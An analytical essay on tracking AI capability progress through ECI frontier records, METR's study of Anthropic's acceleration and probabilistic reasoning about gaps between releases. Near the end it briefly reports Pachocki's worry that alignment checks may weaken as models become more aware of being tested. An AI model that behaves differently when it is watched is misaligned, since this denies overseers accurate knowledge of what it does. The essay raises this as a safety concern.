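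### One developer's trend and the frontier's

The frontier can keep rising while some developers stand still, and one developer can speed up without the frontier doing so.

Google provides a recent example of the first. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 154.6 in February 2026, and no Gemini model released over the next five months scored higher. In about the same period, OpenAI and Anthropic raised the frontier from 156.2 to 162.5. Google's flat stretch therefore doesn't show up in the frontier scores, but someone tracking only Google might have mistaken it for a general plateau. The later Gemini models were from the smaller, cheaper Flash line, so their scores don't rule out that Google had a better model.

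nostalgebraist's finding concerns the second case. OpenAI's ECI trend steepened in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Rough rates worked out from the first and last scores of each period in Epoch AI's table agree with this:

| Developer | Earlier period | Points a year | Later period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 – August 2024 | 2.0 | September 2024 – April 2026 | 15.6 |
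| Anthropic | February 2024 – September 2025 | 12.9 | September 2025 – June 2026 | 22.4 |

OpenAI also gained more than seven points in the five weeks between its two periods, when it released its first reasoning models.

OpenAI's break is so large that the choice of dates hardly matters, but Anthropic's is more sensitive to it. If the second period ends with Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Anthropic's rate is 16 points a year, only 1.3 times the earlier one. Ending with Fable 5, released 12 days later, raises the ratio to 1.7, so a single model can make the change look modest or dramatic. Ending with Claude Opus 5 in July gives 1.4. Anthropic speeds up in all three cases.

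Catching up can also hide a real slowdown at the frontier for a while. If the leader is at 160 and stops improving while a rival at 157 is gaining 20 points a year, the rival takes the lead in less than two months, and the frontier then rises faster than before. But if the rival was improving quickly by repeating what the leader had already worked out, it should slow down after passing the leader. The frontier's slowdown would then appear months after the leader's. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration was this kind of catching up.

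To test for a plateau, one should look at both the frontier score and the developers behind it. A rise in the score is stronger evidence of continued progress when it comes from several companies than when it depends on a single company closing a gap.

### Models the public can't see

Public scores measure the models companies have released, which are often some months behind the ones they have internally. A constant delay doesn't affect the measured rate of progress. If every model comes out three months after the company finishes it, the public curve has the same slope as the private one, shifted three months later.

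A changing delay does affect it. If capability inside companies improves at r points a year and the delay is growing by k years each year, the public score rises at

r(1 − k)

Suppose r is 15, and over a year the typical delay grows from one month to five. The public sees only eight months of progress in those 12 months, or 10 points instead of 15. Progress appears to have slowed by a third, although it hasn't slowed inside the companies. If the delay then stays at five months, the public rate returns to 15. When companies shorten their delays, outsiders see a burst of progress that is equally misleading.

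Anthropic's four-month delay of Mythos and the models OpenAI shelved or delayed in the autumn of 2026 show that such changes happen. The more cautious companies become about release, the more public scores will understate progress. This bias is dangerous for observers who need to know what AI can do inside companies, because it falsely reassures them.

The gap between unreleased and public models is sometimes small. In METR's graph of Anthropic's models, dprkay found two unreleased models that had the same dates as public ones and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the graph's recent rate of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress.

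### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best attempt so far to measure progress from inside a developer. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, METR says it had scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, about 15 interviews with staff, and data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

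METR found that Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported a 1.7-times acceleration, and adding newer unreleased models raised it to 1.9.

METR was confident that training compute had not begun growing faster. It attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. If the 80 percent refers to the extra speed, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

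Outsiders can check little of this. In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose only that text was missing and whether its findings depended on it, which they did. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, which gave it reasons to want a reputation for rapid progress. But Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they set out to find one.

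Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal votes on Slack, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The most useful criticism comes from dprkay, who replotted METR's graph in several ways. The same points fit a sudden jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If so, Anthropic made a one-off gain and is now improving somewhat faster than before, and extending the 1.9 rate would overestimate future progress. METR's evidence counts against a jump with no change in slope. dprkay guesses that the pace is now about double, but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026, and that the whole pattern could still be noise.

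The cause of the acceleration is less settled than the acceleration itself. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. This can be true even if METR is right about training compute, because companies also spend on staff and experiments. Of the 11 researchers quoted in the report, dprkay counted two who mentioned hiring, including one who considered it the biggest factor. If hiring accounts for much of the acceleration, AI contributed less to it than METR estimates.

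METR also says the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look fast. But automating more of the research could speed up progress again, and METR saw no serious bottleneck in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about that, because it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

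The dispute is over whether Anthropic sped up by 50% or by a factor of two, and how much AI contributed. Neither METR nor dprkay finds a slowdown, so much of the dispute doesn't matter for judging whether capability has plateaued.

### Benchmark progress and real work

The strongest sceptical evidence comes from what AI agents do inside the companies that build them. Naam estimates an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmarks are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

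The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment, because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer. Naam notes that an expert who knows the project might be as much as ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, which probably reflects how much messier real work is than a task with an automatic check.

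A gap between performance on benchmarks and on real tasks doesn't by itself show that progress has slowed. If real tasks were always 33 times harder than benchmark tasks, the two trends would rise at the same rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, based on OpenAI's 80 percent horizon growing much more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark-based forecasts had predicted.

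OpenAI's own figures look far more encouraging. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Most of this apparent disagreement comes from the choice of 80 percent. A rough calculation with METR's formula shows why. Treat the two groups of tasks as having typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw the curve that passes through both success rates in each month. The results are:

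| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The horizon at 50 percent success doubled about every five months, a little slower than the benchmark trend, while the horizon at 80 percent barely moved. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, but apparently not much more dependable on short ones. The 80 percent figures are uncertain because they extend a curve drawn through two points to tasks far shorter than either. Still, they agree with Naam's result and show that he and OpenAI can both be right. His figure matters more to people who have to rely on an agent without checking its work.

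Changes in what people delegate could distort either trend, as OpenAI warns, because success varies widely by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25 percent when writing code for running and serving models. Udinmwen (2026) stresses the same contrast in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. If a team split its requests evenly between those two jobs, its agents would succeed 52 percent of the time. If it moved to four monitoring jobs for every coding job, the rate would rise to 68 percent with no change in the model. Researchers may also hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide progress.

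Better agents don't necessarily speed up research. OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some pretraining researchers had developed ideas with the company's coding agent.

METR's November tests of judgement support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long questioned how well benchmarks reflect real use, welcomed the more creative tests and told MIT Technology Review that the weak results didn't surprise him. Epoch AI had already cautioned that the acceleration since 2024 might not extend to work that is hard to verify.

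These results show a weakness but can't yet reveal a trend, because when no model produces a useful evaluation, better and worse models all score zero. METR would have to repeat the tests with later models and find some that succeed before anyone could tell whether judgement is improving slowly or has stalled.

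## What a release gap should do to a forecast

Until the next record, an observer who suspects a slowdown has little to go on except the time since the last one. In this section, a gap is the time between successive records on the ECI, by any developer, unless otherwise noted.

### How often new records come

Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 lists all but the last of these records. GPT-6 Astra set the last one, scoring about 167, when it came out two days later.

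| Record | Release date | Days since last record | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 352 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 40 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 34 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 38 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 84 | 6.6 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 96 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 104 | 2.0 |
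| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 55 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 58 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 61 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 42 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 23 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 47 | 0.8 |
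| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 86 | About 4.5 |

Since Claude 3 Opus, records have come every 54 days on average. The median gap is 49 days, which matches the seven weeks reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The longest is 104 days, or 98 if one dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to its announcement on 25 March.

GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days, which is far outside this range, but progress was not as slow as that suggests. GPT-4 started about three points above the line that Epoch AI fits to the records of that period, and the line didn't reach GPT-4's score until September 2023. So about half of those 352 days came from how far ahead GPT-4 started.

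GPT-4's lead, the longest gap in the series, also ended just before progress sped up. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, less than two months after Claude 3 Opus took the record. A forecaster who took that gap as a sign of a coming slowdown would have been wrong.

Re-estimated scores can also change which models count as records. In an earlier table, with models up to June 2026, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 at 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, so Fable 5 wasn't a record. Without it, the wait before GPT-6 Astra becomes 133 days, the longest since GPT-4's. Whether the summer of 2026 contained an unusual gap therefore depends on a difference of less than a point between two scores, each uncertain by about three points.

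### A worked update

The simplest model assumes that records arrive at random at a constant average rate. If the average gap is m days, the probability of waiting more than t days is

P(gap > t) = e^(−t/m)

If the rate of new records hasn't changed, the mean gap m is 54 days, and the probability of a gap longer than 180 days is 3.6 percent. If records now come half as often, m is 108 days and the probability is 18.9 percent, which is 5.3 times as high.

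Suppose an observer gave the halving a 10 percent chance beforehand, or odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 5.3 gives 5.3 to 9, or 37 percent. Small changes to the list of records barely affect this result. For example, an average gap of 51 days would give 39 percent.

| No record for more than | Probability at the old rate | Probability at half the rate | 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 33% | 57% | 16% |
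| 104 days | 15% | 38% | 23% |
| 180 days | 3.6% | 19% | 37% |
| 352 days | 0.15% | 3.8% | 74% |

The ratio of the two probabilities is e^(t/2m), so with these numbers the odds of a slowdown double with every 75 days that pass without a record. A gap as long as the longest since early 2024 raises the observer's probability of a slowdown only from 10 to 23 percent.

A new record then halves the odds of a slowdown, because records come half as often if progress has slowed. An observer who had reached 23 percent on day 104 would drop back to 13 percent if a record came that day. A gap that has ended is therefore much weaker evidence than an ongoing gap of the same length, which critics who point to a past gap often miss.

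One long gap in a series is also unsurprising. At an unchanged release rate, there was a 93 percent chance that at least one of 17 gaps would exceed 104 days, and a 46 percent chance that at least one would exceed 180 days. An observer who picks out the longest gap after the fact needs to account for the chance that any of the 17 would be that long.

The prior matters about as much as the gap. If the prior is 5 percent instead of 10, a 180-day wait raises the probability to 22 percent. If it is 25 percent, the same wait raises it to 64 percent. The ECI frontier has clearly changed slope only once since GPT-4, when it became steeper, which supports a low prior. But three and a half years is a short history, and that is a reason for a higher one.

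The last row of the table is a warning. On the eve of the 2024 acceleration, an observer using this model would have put the chance of a slowdown at 74 percent. (Nobody could have done exactly this at the time, because the 54-day average comes from later records.)

### What happens when the assumptions go

Companies plan their releases, so records come more regularly than the random model implies. The standard deviation of the gaps between records is 26 days, about half the average gap. If records arrived at random, the two would be about equal.

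One way to model this is to treat each record as the last of four stages, each with a random length. The probability of waiting more than t days is then

P(gap > t) = e^(−x)(1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x = 4t/m

A 180-day gap now has a probability of 0.08 percent at the old rate and 10 percent at half that rate. Such a gap raises the probability that the rate has halved from 10 percent to 93 percent. On this view, half a year without a record would be strong evidence of a slowdown.

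A long gap could also come from a delay that developers share, even if progress hasn't slowed. Developers depend on the same few chip suppliers, work under the same governments and watch one another, so one event can delay several of them. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance, whether or not progress has slowed, that such an event holds up the next record past 180 days. The probability of a gap that long is then 5.1 percent if progress has not slowed and 14.6 percent if it has, so the 10 percent prior rises to only 24 percent instead of 93. Shared delays are rare and the series of gaps since 2024 is short, so it can't show whether 5 percent is the right figure.

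Another problem is that tiny improvements count as records. GPT-5 Pro beat the previous record by 0.3 points, far less than the error in its score. If a new record has to beat the last counted one by at least two points, there have been only nine since GPT-4o, an average of one every 94 days, and the longest gap is the 133 days before GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, a 180-day gap raises the probability from 10 to 23 percent under the random model.

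Developers also react to one another. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. In July, xAI, OpenAI and Meta released models within two days. This clustering produces bursts followed by quiet periods, which are weak evidence about the underlying pace of progress.

A lull at OpenAI alone need not stall the index, even though OpenAI set 13 of the 18 records since February 2024. In Epoch AI's table, the best score among other developers' models never went more than 96 days without rising, or 132 days if a 0.02-point gain by Claude Sonnet 4.5 is ignored. Without OpenAI's models, the best score would usually have been a few points lower, but it would have kept rising. Rivals might have moved more slowly, though, if they hadn't been competing with OpenAI.

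The strongest reason not to lower a forecast during a long gap is that long gaps have so far been poor predictors of a slow trend. The four longest since February 2024 ended in records that added 4.8 points on average, compared with 1.6 for the other 13. Per day, the frontier rose a little faster across the long gaps than across the short ones. However, two of the four records were OpenAI's first reasoning models, so the larger gains may mostly reflect one invention, and GPT-4's lead ended with a gain of only 0.3 points.

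For a 180-day gap, two of the more realistic corrections put the probability of a slowdown at 23 and 24 percent. About 25 percent is a better estimate than either 37 or 93 percent. An observer who sees such a gap should take a slowdown seriously but still think it less likely than not.

### What the cause of the lull changes

The calculation so far treats all gaps alike. If an observer has some idea why a developer has stalled, the forecast for its next generation should change in size, date or both.

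Suppose a hypothetical developer's next base model would normally arrive in 12 months and add 14 ECI points, a year's progress on the current frontier trend. This example ignores any gains from post-training in the meantime.

| Cause | Gain after 12 months | Gain after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| No lull | 14 | 14 |
| Diminishing returns | 10 | 10 |
| Six-month wait for hardware | 0 | 14 to 21 |
| Failed run, repaired in six months | 0 | 14 to 21 |
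| Six-week pause | 0 | 14 |

If returns are diminishing, the model arrives on time but is less capable than expected. The 10 in the table is based on the assumptions that capability follows loss and that this tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by only 70 percent as much as the previous one, as the Chinchilla equation implies. Capability may not follow loss that closely, and Pachocki expects that it won't as models approach the lowest achievable loss.

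Waiting for hardware delays a model but may also make it larger. If the largest training systems keep growing twelvefold every two years, waiting six more months would provide about 1.9 times as much compute (12^0.25). The range runs from 14 points, if the wait adds nothing, to 21, if the model catches up with the trend completely. The same range applies to a model delayed by repairs to its training run, but its release date is much harder to forecast because nobody knows in advance how long the repairs will take.

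A pause should push back a forecast's dates but change little else. At 14 points a year, a six-week pause delays 1.6 points of progress, which is less than the uncertainty in any leading model's score. The containment pauses of 2026 are a partial test of this. After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports OpenAI's claim that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. By the company's own figures, users still got a better model after the delay, though nobody can say what OpenAI would have released without it.

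The ranking of the causes depends on when they are compared. Of the four stalled developers, the one with diminishing returns seems the healthiest after 12 months but is the furthest behind after 18. Many forecasters will be tempted to judge at 12 months, when a delay and a dead end are hardest to tell apart.

Averaging across causes can also mislead. A forecaster might think diminishing returns and a hardware wait are equally likely, and expect a gain after 12 months of zero points from the first and ten from the second. The average is five points, which neither cause would produce, so the forecast should have two peaks, one at zero and one at ten.

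The table omits the best-supported explanation for OpenAI's lull, a shift of effort to reinforcement learning, because such a shift makes the assumption about post-training unreasonable. In 2025, Epoch AI forecast how such a lull would end.

### How earlier revisions turned out

#### After GPT-4.5

*How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* argued that people who believed pretraining had stalled should "update pretty strongly away from short timelines", meaning forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work) will arrive soon. If the success of scaling had persuaded them that it was close, the failure of scaling should count against that. The essay criticized many of them for keeping short timelines after they had stopped believing in scaling. It didn't try to show that pretraining had in fact stalled.

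The principle is sound, but probability theory requires the expected changes in a forecast to cancel out. The essay instead describes good and bad news as moving a forecast equally far. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that a training run will succeed, and success would raise their probability of short timelines from 50 to 52 percent. Failure then has to lower it by 18 points, to 32 percent, because 0.9 × 2 = 0.1 × 18. When nearly everybody expects success, a failure should move forecasts much further than a success would.

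One commenter replied that pretraining only has to scale until it produces a base model that, with reinforcement learning added, can automate AI research. The essayist partly agreed but still thought a large revision was due. Another commenter backed the essayist, arguing that nobody had shown that post-training scales as dependably as pretraining had.

The essay's reasoning holds up better than its premise. OpenAI's loss figures later showed that pretraining could still improve a lot. The best ECI score rose from 142.7 when GPT-4.5 came out to about 167 a year and a half later, or 16 points a year. A forecast that the frontier would slow over those 18 months would have been wrong. But the essay gave no dates or probabilities, so its advice about longer timelines can't be scored.

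#### After GPT-5

The revisions of August 2025 were more public. Obsolete collected headlines from New Scientist, the New Yorker and the Financial Times suggesting that progress was slowing or might have stalled. The view also spread in Washington, where David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote two days after GPT-5's launch that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Soon afterwards, the administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. Obsolete presents this as a real consequence of a false story, but the order of events doesn't show that GPT-5's reception caused the decision.

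GPT-5 was almost exactly on trend. It scored 150.0, and the line that Epoch AI later fitted to the reasoning-era records was at 150.1 on GPT-5's release date. People were disappointed because they had expected more from a model called GPT-5. Over the 13 months after its release, a new record came every 49 days on average, compared with every 58 days in the period from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.

Obsolete forecast that nobody was likely to produce another "GPT-4 moment" until AI could automate AI research. It reasoned that rivals now release models so often that each new one competes with a strong model released a few weeks earlier. This is useful for interpreting gaps, because frequent small steps make every launch look minor even when the yearly total is large. But Obsolete did not define a "GPT-4 moment", so supporters and critics of the forecast could both cite GPT-6 Astra as evidence.

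#### Epoch AI's forecast for GPT-6

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because scaling up post-training would soon require a lot of compute and OpenAI was about to bring many more chips online. It said the prediction could prove wrong for reasons including a shortage of good pretraining data or reinforcement learning environments, and that any return to the old growth in compute might be brief.

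Epoch AI's forecast that larger base models would return is probably right but unconfirmed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research and "big bets" on pretraining and reinforcement learning, which is consistent with a larger training run but doesn't give its size. Outside estimates don't settle the question either, since Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure of 6.6 × 10^25 operations speculative and lists none for OpenAI's flagships from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. The forecast still deserves credit because Epoch AI based it on a cause it had identified for the lull. Someone who had assumed the lull would continue would have missed what came in 2026.

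### Forecasts for the next generation

The easiest forecast to check is Epoch AI's extension of its ECI trend. To get a range, Epoch AI refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the scores, adds the usual scatter of record models around the line, and takes the middle 90 percent of the results. For a record set on 3 September 2026, the forecast was 165.3, with a range of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 fell within that range, although the latest record used in the forecast was almost three months old by then.

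If the straight-line trend since September 2024 continues, the same method gives 170.0 for a record set on 1 January 2027, with a range of 166.2 to 176.4. A model that only just beat Astra's 167 would have been ordinary in November. If the range keeps rising at its recent pace, the same score would fall below it from about the last week of January 2027, and beating the record by so little after that would be real evidence of a slowdown.

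Two strong candidates for a record have already appeared. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and eight days later OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model. The gap after GPT-6 Astra was at most 67 days if Fable 5.2 beats 167, or at most 75 days if only GPT-6.2 Astra does, and neither gap would be unusual.

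OpenAI's release schedule supports a separate forecast. From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, its numbered flagships came out every 58 days on average and never more than 98 days apart. At that pace, and assuming no further pause, the next one is due in mid-January 2027. A wait until late February would only equal the longest gap so far. This forecast covers the release date, not whether the next model will have a new base.

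Pachocki's forecast concerns the base model itself. In OpenAI's essay on perplexity, he expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model typically gives the correct next token of OpenAI's code a probability of about one half. Getting there from 0.76 would take OpenAI between five and 17 months, depending on whether the 2026 rate lasts. If the model at 0.76 dates from around September 2026, as gw's account suggests, OpenAI would reach that range between early 2027 and early 2028.

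Pachocki is extrapolating from recent progress in his forecast, and he warns that developers may not be testing for the new abilities yet. He also expects today's main methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse and models to become more aware of being tested, so the abilities could be present before anybody measures them. He wants developers to agree not to go below a certain loss until they can monitor models better. If they adopted a limit above 0.70, OpenAI would reach 0.70 later for reasons unrelated to how hard the training is.

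As it stands, the forecast would be hard to prove wrong, because the essay doesn't define "transformative" and so many models are doing striking things that something will probably qualify. A testable version would specify a task that models at 0.76 can't do and predict that a model at 0.70 will do it.

Pachocki also thinks that AI systems could conceivably produce an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining in 2027, like the run of mathematical results in 2026. He argues by analogy with mathematics, where simple ideas have gone unnoticed for years, as they have in deep learning. He concedes that deep learning depends more on experiments, which take chips and time however good the ideas are. This possibility is a reason to widen forecasts for 2027 upwards, but not yet to move their central estimate.

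### A checklist for the next gap

1. **Identify the gap.** It may be a wait for one company's next product, for its next base model, or for a new record by anyone. Only the last belongs in the calculation above.
2. **Start the clock late if the leader began ahead.** GPT-6 Astra was above the trend line at release, and the line caught up with it in mid-October 2026.
3. **Ignore tiny records.** Require a gain of two points. The average gap is then 94 days, and the odds of a slowdown double about every 130 days without a record.
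4. **Look for a shared delay.** If several developers are waiting for the same chips or have paused for the same reason, move the expected date and leave the trend alone.
5. **Forecast size and date separately for each plausible cause**, and don't average them into an outcome that none of them predicts.
6. **When the record comes, halve the odds and look at its size.** A large gain after a long wait can put the frontier back on its old line, while a gain of a few tenths leaves it further behind.
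7. **Write down the revised probability, with a date and a score that would reverse it.**
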